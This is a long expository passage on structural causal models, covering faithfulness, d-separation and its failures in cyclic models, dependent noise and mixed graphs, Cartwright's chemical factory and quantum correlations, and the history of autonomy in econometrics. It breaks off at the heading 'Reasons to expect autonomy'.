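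A distribution is faithful to a graph if its only independences are those that d-separation finds. The garden's distribution is unfaithful, which can mislead anyone who tries to infer the graph from the data. Since season and wetness are independent, the table also factorises along Z → X ← Y, which has one arrow fewer than the true graph of these three variables. Someone who preferred the simplest graph would conclude that wet pavements turn the sprinkler on. Wang and colleagues report that exact cancellation has probability zero if one draws the probabilities at random, but that faithful distributions can come arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones. With limited data, a near-cancellation would be just as misleading.

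The functions, unlike the graph alone, let us distinguish an independence that the equations guarantee from one that results from a coincidental cancellation. Mayer (2025), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, defines the history of a quantity as the smallest set of noise terms that determines it. He proves that two quantities' histories have no noise terms in common if and only if the quantities are independent under every distribution that keeps the noise terms independent and assigns probability zero to the same events as the original distribution.

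In the garden, the history of the season is U_Z, and the history of wetness is U_Z, U_X and U_Y. These histories overlap, so whether season and wetness are independent depends on the particular probabilities. In Makhija's model, the effects of A on Y always cancel and Y is always 0. Its history is therefore empty, and it is independent of A whatever the distribution of the noise. We can't derive this independence from d-separation, because the graph has an arrow from A to Y.

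Conditioning on a fact can make independent noise terms dependent. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are coin flips and we learn that they came up the same. Each flip still depends only on its own noise term, but the two are now perfectly correlated. Mayer therefore also requires, when defining a history given some fact, that the noise terms inside the history remain independent of those outside it once we know that fact.

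Mayer's criterion also covers quantities that aren't variables in the graph, such as sums. Suppose V₁ is the rain on a flower bed, in millimetres, and V₂ is the water a gardener adds to reach a daily target. She picks the target without regard to the rain and always sets it higher than any rainfall. The total V₁ + V₂ equals the target, so it is independent of V₁. D-separation doesn't apply because the total isn't in the graph.

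Mayer shows that an observer who knew only the distribution could use this independence to find the direction of causation, assuming that it isn't a coincidence of the particular probabilities and that no variable is completely determined by its parents. V₁ equals the total minus V₂, so V₁'s history must lie within the combined histories of the total and V₂. V₁'s history shares nothing with the total's, so it must lie entirely within V₂'s. V₁'s own noise therefore affects V₂, which it can do only through V₁, so rain is a cause of watering. Mayer calls this a toy setting, and the argument relies heavily on the no-coincidence assumption, but it doesn't require the observer to know the functions in advance.

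### What fails when the graph has loops

Models with loops may have no solution or several, but d-separation can fail even when there is exactly one. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, give an example with four independent, normally distributed noise terms:

X₁ := U₁

X₂ := U₂

X₃ := X₁X₄ + U₃

X₄ := X₂X₃ + U₄

X₃ and X₄ affect each other. The equations have exactly one solution unless X₁X₂ = 1, which has probability zero. By the rules above, X₃ and X₄ together d-separate X₁ from X₂, because at least one of X₃ and X₄ is a non-collider on every path between X₁ and X₂. Yet X₁ and X₂ are dependent given X₃ and X₄.

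We can see why by writing out the joint density. Since U₃ = X₃ − X₁X₄ and U₄ = X₄ − X₂X₃, it is

φ(x₁) φ(x₂) φ(x₃ − x₁x₄) φ(x₄ − x₂x₃) |1 − x₁x₂|,

where φ is the density of a standard normal variable. The last factor comes from the change of variables from U₃ and U₄ to X₃ and X₄. With x₃ and x₄ fixed, each of the other factors contains x₁ or x₂ but not both, so without the last one X₁ and X₂ would be independent. But |1 − x₁x₂| doesn't split into a part for x₁ and a part for x₂. In an acyclic model with additive noise, the corresponding factor is always 1.

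In a linear model with loops, this factor is a constant and causes no problem. Bongers and colleagues accordingly find that d-separation still holds for linear models with a unique solution, provided that every equation includes some noise and the noise has a density. Pearl and Rina Dechter published a theorem that d-separation also holds for discrete models, but Radford Neal found a counterexample. Bongers and colleagues repair the theorem by requiring the equations to have a unique solution for every set of variables that includes all its own ancestors, not just for the whole system.

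Other cyclic models need a weaker rule called σ-separation, which guarantees fewer independences. The rule comes from solving the equations of each loop together and replacing them with the solution, which leaves an acyclic model. In the example, X₃ = (U₃ + X₁U₄)/(1 − X₁X₂). Both X₁ and X₂ have arrows into X₃, so X₃ is a collider, and the graph correctly shows that conditioning on it makes X₁ and X₂ dependent. The replacement works if each loop has a unique solution given the variables that feed into it.

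### From the distribution back to equations

The theorem also has a converse: if a distribution factorises along a DAG, some Markovian model with that graph generates it. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) gives a construction that takes two lines. Let the noise terms be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and set

Vᵢ := F⁻¹(Uᵢ | paᵢ).

Here F(v | paᵢ) is the probability that Vᵢ is at most v given its parents, and F⁻¹(u | paᵢ) is the smallest v for which F(v | paᵢ) is at least u. For example, suppose a pavement is dry, damp or flooded with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for some values of its parents. The equation then returns "dry" for noise up to 0.5, "damp" for noise above 0.5 and up to 0.8, and "flooded" for noise above 0.8.

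This works in general because F⁻¹(u | paᵢ) is at most v exactly when u is at most F(v | paᵢ). A uniform noise term satisfies this with probability F(v | paᵢ), so Vᵢ has the right distribution given its parents. The new model is Markovian, so by the causal Markov theorem its joint distribution is the product of these conditional distributions, which is the distribution we started with.

The construction works for any graph along which the distribution factorises, including graphs with arrows that are causally absurd. The following model runs the garden backwards, again with independent uniform noise:

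S := 1 if U_S < 0.5, otherwise 0

Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.8S, otherwise 0

X := 1 if U_X < 0.34 + 0.32Y, otherwise 0

Z := 1 if U_Z < q(X, Y), otherwise 0

where q(1, 1) = 8/11, q(1, 0) = 16/17, q(0, 1) = 1/17 and q(0, 0) = 3/11. In this model, slippery pavements become wet, wet pavements turn on the sprinkler, and the two together bring on the season. For a dry-season day with the sprinkler on and a wet, slippery pavement, it gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.66 × 8/11 = 0.216. The original model gives 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216, and the two agree on the other fifteen combinations as well.

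With four variables, there are 24 acyclic graphs that have an arrow between every pair, one for each ordering of the variables. All of them fit the garden's distribution perfectly, so a perfect fit can't confirm the equations. The data can still count against a graph with missing arrows by contradicting the independences it implies.

Even with the right graph, the data don't determine the functions. Wang and colleagues point out that different combinations of function and noise can give the same distribution. For example, we could replace U_Y with 1 − U_Y in the garden's equation for wetness, but only in the rainy season. Since 1 − U_Y is also uniform, every probability stays the same. But on the day simulated earlier, with the sprinkler off in the rainy season and U_Y = 0.35, the original equation makes the pavement wet and the new one doesn't.

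The fit also cannot show that the noise in the real garden is independent. The backwards model has independent noise by construction, although its equations describe nothing that happens in the garden.

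## Judging whether the noise is independent

Even a perfect fit can't show that the noise is independent, so we have to judge independence mainly from what we know about the causes the equations leave out. The main danger is an omitted factor that contributes to the noise in two equations. Selecting cases on a common effect of the variables can also make noise terms dependent in the sample, even if they are independent in the population.

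### Omitted common causes

Reichenbach's principle of the common cause links dependence to omitted causes. In the simple version that Papineau (2025) gives in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, if two quantities aren't independent, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. Reichenbach's own 1956 version adds that the common cause screens the two off from each other. According to *Should Causal Models always be Markovian?*, his diagrams of this pattern were the first Bayesian networks, though the name came nearly thirty years later.

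If the noise terms of two variables are dependent, then by the common cause principle, either they have a common cause or one causes the other. In both cases, some factor outside the model affects both variables. So if we are confident that there is no such factor, we can conclude that the noise terms are independent.

Papineau points out that any quantity has an indefinite number of causes, and that causal inference would be impossible if researchers had to include them all, rather than only the causes shared by the variables they study. In one of his examples, anxiety is correlated with high blood pressure. This could be because social class affects both, even though neither causes the other.

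Researchers in different disciplines disagree about how often they can rule out dependent noise. Papineau reports that epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think a careful choice of variables is often enough, while enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials. Econometricians are somewhere in between.

### Selection and trends

Suppose the garden's owner records the season, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, but only on days when the pavement is slippery. Across all days, the sprinkler raises the probability of a wet pavement by 50 percentage points in either season. In the owner's records for the rainy season, the pavement is wet on 86% of days with the sprinkler off and 99% of days with it on, a difference of 13 points.

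The records are misleading because a day with the sprinkler off usually gets into them only if something else wetted the pavement. Among recorded rainy-season days, U_Y is below 0.4 on 86% of days with the sprinkler off and 44% of days with it on. Among all rainy-season days, recorded or not, the figure is 40% in both cases. Selection has made the noise for wetness depend on the noise for the sprinkler in the records.

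The definition of a study's population can have the same effect. Papineau notes that if anxiety and excess weight both raise blood pressure, they will be negatively correlated among people with the same blood pressure.

He also discusses a correlation that arises without selection or a common cause. Water levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so knowing one helps to predict the other. Reichenbach's principle therefore has exceptions, and noise terms can be dependent just because they both drift over time. Comparing year-to-year changes instead of the values themselves often removes this kind of correlation.

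### A failure that shows in the data

Dependent noise sometimes produces a dependence that the graph forbids. Take the chain Z → X → Y with these equations:

Z := U_Z

X := Z + U_X

Y := X + U_Y

Each noise term has variance 1. If all three are independent, Z and Y are independent given X. In a linear model we can check this with the partial covariance, which is the covariance that remains after we subtract from Z and Y their best linear predictions from X:

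Cov(Z, Y) − Cov(Z, X) × Cov(X, Y) / Var(X).

With independent noise, the partial covariance is 1 − 1 × 2/2 = 0. If U_Z and U_Y instead have covariance 0.5, Cov(Z, Y) rises to 1.5 and Cov(X, Y) to 2.5, while the other two terms stay the same. The partial covariance is then 1.5 − 1 × 2.5/2 = 0.25, but the chain implies 0. Regressing Y on X also overstates the effect of X, with a slope of 2.5/2 = 1.25, although raising X by one unit raises Y by only 1.

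The data show that the model is wrong, but not whether its noise is dependent or its graph is missing an arrow from Z to Y. Adding the arrow gives the equation Y := X + 0.5Z + U′, which has independent noise of variance 0.75 and produces exactly the same variances and covariances as the dependent noise. Raising Z by one unit would raise Y by 1 if the noise is dependent, but by 1.5 if the arrow is missing.

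Whether the test detects the failure depends on which noise terms are dependent. If U_Z and U_X have covariance 0.5 and U_Y is independent of both, the partial covariance is 1.5 − 1.5 × 3/3 = 0, so the chain passes the test. But regressing X on Z gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1.

### A failure that doesn't show

Suppose someone has records of the garden's sprinkler (X) and wetness (Y) but not the season (Z), and draws the graph X → Y. Any distribution of two variables factorises along this graph, so the records can't be used to rule it out. The equation Y := 1 if U < 0.34 + 0.32X, with U uniform and independent of X, exactly reproduces the recorded distribution of Y given X.

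But the season is now part of the noise for both variables. On 10% of dry-season days and 40% of rainy-season days, the pavement gets wet whether or not the sprinkler runs. Of the days with the sprinkler on, 80% are in the dry season, so 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 16% are days of this kind. Among days with the sprinkler off, the figure is 34%. If the noise terms were independent, the two figures would be equal.

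The two-variable model underestimates the sprinkler's effect. Overall, the pavement is wet 32 percentage points more often when the sprinkler is on, but within each season the difference is 50 points.

Checking noise terms in pairs can also miss a dependence, even for someone who could observe them. In the earlier example, the third of three bits is the exclusive-or of the other two (1 exactly when they differ), and no pairwise check would reveal the dependence. Asking about omitted factors is safer. Someone who knew how the bits arose would notice that the first coin flip affects both the first equation and the third.

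### Adding the cause or marking the dependence

The most informative remedy is to add the common cause to the graph. Putting the season back into the garden model makes the remaining noise terms independent. In the linear chain, suppose that U_Z = C + N_Z and U_Y = C + N_Y, where C, N_Z and N_Y are independent and each has variance 0.5. Then U_Z and U_Y have the covariance of 0.5, and adding C to the graph with arrows to Z and Y makes the noise independent. We can draw C even if nobody has measured it, but then we can't adjust for it in the data.

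If we don't know what the common cause is, we can join the two variables with a double-headed arrow instead, which gives a mixed graph. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) explains that this is useful because infinitely many DAGs with hidden variables can imply the same independences among the observed variables, and researchers often know little about the hidden ones.

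*On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (Zhao, 2025) sets out in full a mechanical rule for turning a DAG with hidden variables into a mixed graph. The mixed graph has an arrow A → B between two observed variables if the DAG has that arrow or a directed path from A to B through hidden variables alone. It has a double-headed arrow A ↔ B if the DAG has a path between them through hidden variables alone, with no colliders and with arrowheads pointing into both A and B. In the four-variable garden, hiding the season therefore adds X ↔ Y. Hiding wetness only turns the paths to slipperiness into direct arrows, X → S and Z → S. It adds no double-headed arrow because wetness is not a common cause of any other variables.

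D-separation also works for mixed graphs if we count a double-headed arrow as having an arrowhead at each end. In the chain with Z ↔ Y added, no variable can block the path Z ↔ Y, so the graph no longer implies the independence that the data contradicted.

A missing double-headed arrow should imply independence between whole groups of noise terms, not just between pairs. Zhao requires that if no double-headed arrow joins one group of variables to another, the noise terms of the first group, taken together, are independent of those of the second. He contrasts this with a definition by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which adds a double-headed arrow when two noise terms are correlated. Under that definition, the three bits would have no double-headed arrows. Under Zhao's condition they need at least two, because with only one, the remaining bit would have to be independent of the other two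 together, which it is not.

### Whether a double-headed arrow needs a hidden cause

Zhao argues that a mixed graph doesn't have to stand for some larger, unspecified DAG, although many researchers treat it as shorthand for one. On his reading, the model consists of equations with dependent noise, and a double-headed arrow shows that two noise terms are dependent but not why. He points out that Sewall Wright already used both single-headed and double-headed arrows in 1920.

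Zhao proves that the standard rules for reasoning about interventions follow from assumptions about only the variables in the mixed graph. A larger DAG that includes hidden variables would require us to make sense of interventions on them without knowing what they are. Zhao also thinks that using the larger DAG encourages researchers to explain the double-headed arrows they include, when they should be defending the arrows they leave out.

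The two readings sometimes allow different distributions. They allow the same ones when, within each set of variables connected by double-headed arrows, every pair is joined directly by such an arrow, as in the chain and the garden. In those cases, observational data can't settle the dispute, which is about what the graph means.

Zhao's reading of the double-headed arrow doesn't commit its users to Reichenbach's principle, and it seems right as an account of what the arrow means. It is less helpful for deciding whether to leave an arrow out. People usually leave one out because they think nothing omitted from the graph affects both variables, and inferring independent noise from that requires something like Reichenbach's principle. Zhao also recommends drawing a common cause explicitly when there are scientific grounds for believing in it, even if it is unmeasured.

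### Cartwright's chemical factory

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that including every common cause is enough. Gebharter and Retzlaff (2020), in *A new proposal how to handle counterexamples to Markov causation*, reconstruct her best-known example, from the 1990s. A factory makes a useful chemical by a process that works 80% of the time. Whenever it works, it also makes a pollutant, and the two go into separate tanks. When it fails, it makes neither. Neither the chemical nor the pollutant causes the other, and Cartwright stipulates that the factory is their only common cause.

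If the factory screened the two products off from each other, they would be independent whenever it was running. The table compares the probabilities for a running factory, ignoring the small chance that something gets into a tank by another route.

| | Cartwright's factory | If the products were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and pollutant | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Chemical only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Pollutant only | 0 | 0.16 |
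| Neither | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the factory is running, the probability of finding the pollutant is 0.8. If we also find the chemical, it rises to about 1. The example's structural equations are "chemical := factory × U₁" and "pollutant := factory × U₂", where each noise term is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. U₁ and U₂ must always be equal to give the right probabilities. The noise terms are therefore as dependent as they can be, even though, by assumption, no omitted cause affects both variables.

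A natural reply is that something must determine whether the process works. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward suggested in 1999 that the model omits an intermediate event, the firing of the process. The factory causes the firing with probability 0.8, and the firing then produces both substances and screens them off from each other. Pearl's general outlook leads to a similar answer. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, he prefers to treat nature's laws as deterministic and chance as ignorance of omitted factors. Any factor that determined whether the process worked would affect both tanks. Cartwright answered in 2002 that her example contains no such intermediate event. The disagreement is over whether a single chancy step can produce two effects without an intermediate event.

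Clark Glymour said that this factory is "nowhere". Gebharter and Retzlaff reply that no scientific evidence rules such causes out. That lack of evidence is a weak reason to expect such a cause in practice, but it may be enough to deny that the causal Markov condition is a necessary truth.

They also report an argument by Gerhard Schurz against hidden common causes in such cases. When the factory is idle, the chemical and the pollutant are uncorrelated. Schurz argues that a second common cause should keep them correlated even then, unless its effects happened to cancel. His argument doesn't seem right, because the hidden factor might matter only while the factory is running. For example, a temperature fluctuation could determine whether the reaction works but would have no effect in an empty reactor.

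In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward restate their case and question Cartwright's claim that the condition typically fails when chancy causes have by-products. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argue that violations would conflict with widely shared expectations, such as that there are no spontaneous correlations. They also try to derive the condition from modularity, which is a separate dispute. Cartwright's factory shows the conflict. If it runs all week without changing state, the contents of its two tanks still vary together, and nothing else that varies accounts for it. This makes the example look odd but doesn't refute it, because Cartwright can reply that the expectation is wrong for causes of this kind.

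Gebharter and Retzlaff accept the example as Cartwright describes it and change the graph. They join the chemical and the pollutant with a dashed double-headed arrow, which in their notation stands for a non-causal dependence. This dependence arises from a "distribution condition", a law or background fact that determines how parts or quantities are divided once the cause has acted. In the factory, this is presumably the chemistry that makes the pollutant an unavoidable by-product. In another of their examples, a stone of mass m on a mountain top may break in two, with one part falling down each side. If one part has mass m₁, the other has mass m − m₁, because mass is conserved.

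Formally, the dashed arrow works like one for a hidden common cause. It allows the two products to be dependent while the factory is running, but it doesn't carry the effect of an intervention on one product to the other. If someone puts the chemical into its tank by hand, no pollutant appears in the other tank. An ordinary arrow from chemical to pollutant would allow the added chemical to affect the pollutant.

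One of their illustrations is less convincing. An uncle's will leaves four million dollars to his nephew and six million to his niece, and a coin toss after his death decides whether the will takes effect. The two inheritances are correlated even given that he has died. But the coin toss is an ordinary common cause of both, and the correlation disappears once we know the result.

Schurz proposes a different repair in *Interactive Causes*, weakening the Markov condition so that some common causes, which he calls interactive, need not screen off their effects from one another. Gebharter and Retzlaff object that this could leave the remaining dependence as a brute fact, whereas they want every dependence to correspond to a path in the graph. They concede that distinguishing their dashed arrows from hidden common causes is still an open problem.

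Their repair keeps the Markov condition, but only for the mixed graph. The plain DAG, with one arrow from the factory to each product, still fails to factorise the distribution. Anyone using a DAG therefore has to rule out both omitted common causes and single chance events that set two of the variables at once.

### Quantum correlations

Physics provides a more serious case than the factory. A source emits two photons in a shared, entangled quantum state, and they travel in opposite directions. Each meets a polarising filter with a detector behind it. For a suitable quantum state, whenever the two filters have the same setting, either both detectors register a photon or neither does. On the standard interpretation, the quantum state and the settings don't determine which of these happens, so these causes don't screen off the two results from each other.

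A simple version of an argument by the physicist John Bell shows why adding a hidden common cause does not work. Suppose each filter can be set to 0°, 60° or 120°. If neither photon's behaviour depends on the distant filter, the hidden cause must fix in advance whether each photon would pass at each angle. These outcomes must be the same for both photons, since the detectors always agree when the filters are at the same angle. With three angles and only two possible outcomes, at least two angles must have the same outcome. So if experimenters choose two different angles at random, independently of the hidden cause, the detectors should agree at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they agree a quarter of the time, and experiments of this type support quantum mechanics.

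The same argument applies if we draw a double-headed arrow between the two detectors, as Gebharter and Retzlaff would. The arrow removes the conflict with the Markov condition, but in a structural model each detector's result is still a function of its filter setting and its noise. The noise values would therefore fix the results for all three angles in advance, as the hidden cause did. However dependent the noise terms are, no joint distribution of them can give the right probabilities unless the noise also depends on the settings. Zhao notes that his equation models don't cover all quantum models, and that ordinary arrows have a local interpretation in them.

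Bohmian mechanics, a minority view among physicists, restores screening off by describing the common cause in more detail, but it has to allow one filter's setting to affect the distant photon. Pearl sets such experiments aside as esoteric and keeps his deterministic equations, partly because they match how people think about causes. This is reasonable for gardens and drug trials, where dependent noise is far more likely to come from a common cause the modeler left out.

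## Judging whether the mechanisms are stable and autonomous

The backwards model of the garden has independent noise and fits the data as well as the original, but the two models differ in how many equations we must rewrite when something in the garden changes. Suppose the owner fits a timer that runs the sprinkler on half of all days, whatever the season. In the original model, we rewrite only the equation for the sprinkler, but in the backwards model we would also have to rewrite the equation for the season, even though the timer does not affect the season.

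A mechanism is autonomous if it stays the same when other mechanisms change. We can't tell from records of undisturbed days whether an equation has this property, so we have to judge it from what we know about the processes or from what happened when one of them changed.

### Three claims that often go together

Writers on causation use "autonomy", "invariance" and "independent mechanisms" for at least three different claims about a structural equation:

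- It holds whatever values its inputs take.
- It stays the same when another mechanism changes, which is autonomy proper.
- Knowing it tells us nothing about the other equations.

In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) discusses an equation that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives. If the equation is causal, it should still hold when someone changes the amount of water or fertiliser. Woodward calls this "functional form invariance" and stresses that it has limits. The equation may hold for modest changes in water and fertiliser but will certainly fail if someone heats the plant to 1000°C. He thinks physical laws have limits too, though wider ones.

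It also matters which changes we consider, since almost any generalisation survives some of them. In Woodward's example, if all the coins in a pocket are dimes, they will still all be dimes when the weather changes. But putting a different coin in the pocket won't turn it into a dime, so the generalisation will no longer hold.

An equation can hold for every value of its inputs without being autonomous. Take a chain with these equations:

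X := 2Z + U_X

Y := 3X + U_Y

Substituting X := 2Z + U_X into Y := 3X + U_Y gives Y = 6Z + 3U_X + U_Y, which correctly predicts how Y responds when someone sets Z to any value. The coefficient 6 is the product of coefficients from two mechanisms. If something halves the effect of Z on X, so that X := Z + U_X, the 6 drops to 3 even though the process that sets Y hasn't changed.

Economists call the substituted version a reduced-form equation. Woodward uses an example of two variables that affect each other to show that nobody can change one coefficient of such equations without changing others. He wants the coefficients of a causal model to be separately changeable, and calls this coefficient invariance. It is a stronger requirement than the autonomy of whole equations. In the plant example, it would mean that someone could interfere with the effect of water without changing the effect of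 fertiliser. A structural causal model has one mechanism per variable and doesn't require coefficient invariance, and Woodward doesn't claim that real plants satisfy it.

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that the "principle of independent causal mechanisms", popular in machine learning, combines two principles. In the interventional version, intervening on one mechanism doesn't affect the others. In the statistical version, it is as if nature drew each mechanism independently from a pool of possible ones, so data about one mechanism provide no information about another.

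Lange and Kording think the statistical version often fails to describe how people learn. Someone who enters an unfamiliar, dimly lit room and finds a push button instead of a switch will guess that the button works the lights, because similar objects tend to have similar effects. The interventional version can still hold in such cases. If a garden has two sprinklers of the same make, adjusting one needn't affect the other, but if one sticks in cold weather, we should expect the other to stick too.

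Predicting the effect of an intervention requires only the interventional version. The statistical version helps in guessing the direction of an arrow from data. One approach is to prefer the direction in which describing the two mechanisms together is no shorter than describing them separately.

Many definitions don't separate the two ideas. For example, *Superposition Without Interference?*, a 2026 paper on language models, states the principle that a change in one mechanism "does not inform or influence" any other. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which models data from several domains, draws a further conclusion from the same principle. It assumes that whether one mechanism differs in a given domain is independent of whether another does, though each mechanism has its own probability of changing. This may be a reasonable assumption, but it doesn't follow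 from autonomy. A new government might rewrite the tax rules and the benefit rules in the same month, even though it could have changed either alone.

Wang and colleagues say that independent noise and autonomy together imply the principle of independent mechanisms. With two variables, the principle means that P(y | x) stays the same when the distribution of X changes. Independent noise and autonomy do imply this stability, but they don't imply that knowing one mechanism tells us nothing about another. The two sprinklers could have independent noise and autonomous equations, and we could still learn about one from the other.

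### Two changes to the garden

We can use the garden's four equations to check which probabilities stay the same after a change. The first change replaces the gardener's rule with a fair coin toss, so that X := 1 if U_X < 0.5, whatever the season. The second restores the gardener's rule and raises the probability of a dry season, P(Z = 1), from 0.5 to 0.8. The table gives the results.

| | Original garden | Coin toss sets the sprinkler | Dry season on 80% of days |
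|---|---|---|---|
| P(Z = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(X = 1 given Z = 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(X = 1 given Z = 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1, Z = 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1, Z = 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| P(X = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| P(Z = 1 given X = 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| P(Z = 1 given X = 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

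The coin toss doesn't affect how water wets the pavement, so P(Y = 1 given X, Z) stays the same. But P(Y = 1 given X = 1) rises from 0.66 to 0.75. In the original garden, 80% of days with the sprinkler on are in the dry season, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. With the coin toss, only half are, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

Someone who had left out the season and fitted Y := 1 if U < 0.34 + 0.32X would now need to replace the threshold with 0.25 + 0.5X. The threshold changes because the fitted equation mixed the wetness mechanism with the gardener's habit of watering mostly in the dry season. Without the season in the model, it would look as if the new way of controlling the sprinkler had altered the pavement.

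Some philosophers have proposed that if A causes B, the probability of B given A should be the same however A comes about. The sprinkler would fail this test, since the pavement is wet on 66% of days when the gardener turns it on and 75% of days when it is turned on by coin toss. Woodward rejects the test because one way of bringing about A may coincide with changes in B's other causes. Instead, the part of the effect due to A alone should stay the same. In the garden, the sprinkler's effect within each season stays at 0.5 under both changes.

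The coin toss also removes the coincidence that made wetness independent of the season. The pavement is now wet on 35% of dry-season days and 65% of rainy-season days. An independence that depends on a balance between two mechanisms usually disappears when only one of them changes.

If we factorise the joint distribution in causal order, as P(Z) P(X | Z), the longer dry season changes only P(Z). If we reverse the arrow and factorise it as P(X) P(Z | X), both factors change. P(X = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and P(Z = 1 | X = 1) rises from 0.8 to 0.94. P(Z = 1 | X = 0) changes too, so someone using the reversed network would have to revise all three of its numbers.

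The right order does not always have fewer altered factors, so a single change can fail to distinguish the two directions. The fair coin toss happens to leave P(X = 1) at 0.5, so it changes just one factor in either order. If the coin came up "on" 70% of the time, both factors would change in the reversed order.

### How economists came to ask the question

Economists had to think about autonomy early because they wanted to advise on policies that nobody had tried. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch introduced the term. *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics* (Qin, 2014) dates it and its companion term, "confluence", to around 1930.

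*Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011) explains the difficulty that worried Frisch. Suppose that three variables satisfy two linear relations, apart from small random errors. Each relation is a plane in three-dimensional space, so the data cluster around the line where the planes cross. Infinitely many planes pass through that line, and we can't determine from the data which two are the real ones. Someone who fits a plane anyway will get definite coefficients, but Frisch dismissed these as "fictitious determinateness created by random errors". He looked outside the data for information to identify the autonomous relations.

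In his memorandum *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1938), Frisch applied this concern to Jan Tinbergen's statistical study of business cycles for the League of Nations. He called the study perhaps the most important recent advance in the field, but denied that it tested business cycle theories. He complained that Tinbergen more or less assumed that equations fitted to data are of the same kind as those in a theory.

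Frisch's student Trygve Haavelmo explained in 1943 what the theoretical equations add. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) describes his starting point, a pair of equations in which two variables affect each other. For example, if x := 0.5y + u_x and y := 0.5x + u_y, with independent noise of equal variance, regressing y on x gives a slope of 0.8. The coefficient 0.5 is therefore the wrong slope for predicting y from an observed x, and Haavelmo asked what it was for.

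Haavelmo considered a planning problem in which the government adjusts its spending to keep national income at a chosen level, while consumption and private investment continue to follow their old equations. The coefficient in the consumption equation then gives the effect on consumption of changing income by one unit. Haavelmo assumed autonomy when he stipulated that only the income equation would change, and models today compute interventions in much the same way. People took a long time to understand this point. Pearl recounts a 1992 debate in which a statistician and an economist disagreed about what such coefficients mean, and both quoted Haavelmo in support.

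Kawalec (2017), in *On the origin and meta-principles of causal inference*, concludes that Haavelmo more likely took the idea from Frisch than from George Katona, who interviewed American businessmen about wartime price controls.

Haavelmo's best-known illustration of autonomy, from 1944, is a car. By testing a car on a flat, dry road, we could find an accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed. This would be enough for driving at a chosen speed under those conditions. But it wouldn't help anyone understand the engine, and it could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed, whereas the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold.

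Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. He considered all the structures an economy might plausibly have, and called a relation more autonomous if it holds in a larger share of them. A relation made by combining several others is usually less autonomous than each of them, and never more. He also distinguished autonomy from persistence, because a relation with little autonomy can last for decades if nothing disturbs it.

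In another of his examples, banks raise interest rates whenever firms borrow more than households save, and this excess borrowing also pushes up prices. In the data, prices therefore rise when interest rates rise. But if the banks abandoned this policy and raised rates on their own initiative, borrowing would fall and prices would rise more slowly. A government that relied on the fragile relation in the data to control prices would move them in the wrong direction.

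Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, imagined a prankster who mixes a demand equation with a supply equation and presents the result as demand. To put numbers on this, let the quantity sold be q and the price p, and ignore the noise:

- demand: q = 100 − 2p
- supply: q = 10 + p
- two-thirds of the first plus one-third of the second: q = 70 − p

The market settles at p = 30 and q = 40, which satisfies all three equations. The mixture slopes downwards, as a demand equation should. Adding noise to demand and supply doesn't reveal the mixture either, because any data that satisfy the two true equations also satisfy the mixture. But if a new farming method raises supply to q = 40 + p, the price drops to 20 and the quantity rises to 60. The true demand equation still holds, while the mixture predicts a quantity of 50.

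Outside knowledge can reveal when a supposed demand equation is actually a mixture of the supply and demand equations. If rainfall affects supply and we are sure that it doesn't affect demand directly, rainfall will appear in any such mixture but not in the true demand equation.

In 1953, Herbert Simon defined causal order using equations that can be changed separately. In one of his examples, the weather affects the size of the wheat crop, which affects the price of wheat. Changing the equation for the crop alters the crop and the price but not the weather. Since algebra can produce equivalent equations with a different order, the causal direction depends on which equations someone could change separately.

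Economists didn't all mean the same thing by autonomy. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a discussion in which Herman Wold says that Frisch meant a feature, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. Tjalling Koopmans meant an equation that we can take from one model and put into another. In the same volume, Haavelmo says that the link between an old and a new economic regime may be a parameter rather than the expected value of y for a given x. In the garden example, the link is the sprinkler's effect of 0.5, since the 66% figure no longer holds under the coin toss.

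According to *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* (Hoover, 2012), economists largely neglected the topic until Robert Lucas revived it in 1976. Lucas blamed the poor predictions of the large economic models of the 1960s and 1970s on equations that failed when policy changed. The usual explanation is that people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do. For example, households might save most of a tax cut they think is temporary but spend most of one they think is permanent. A spending equation fitted to years of temporary tax cuts would then fail when the government makes a cut permanent.

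Pearl thinks this "Lucas critique" shows only that we need to specify the model correctly and ask the right question. If a policy has side effects, we should include them in the model and ask about the whole policy instead of only the variable it was meant to change. This is sound advice, and adding expectations to the spending equation could make it stable, but modellers can include only the side effects they foresee. Pearl also objects to relying on judgements from outside the model about which parameters are invariant. Such judgements seem hard to avoid, though, since treating an equation as structural is already one.

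### Reasons to expect autonomy

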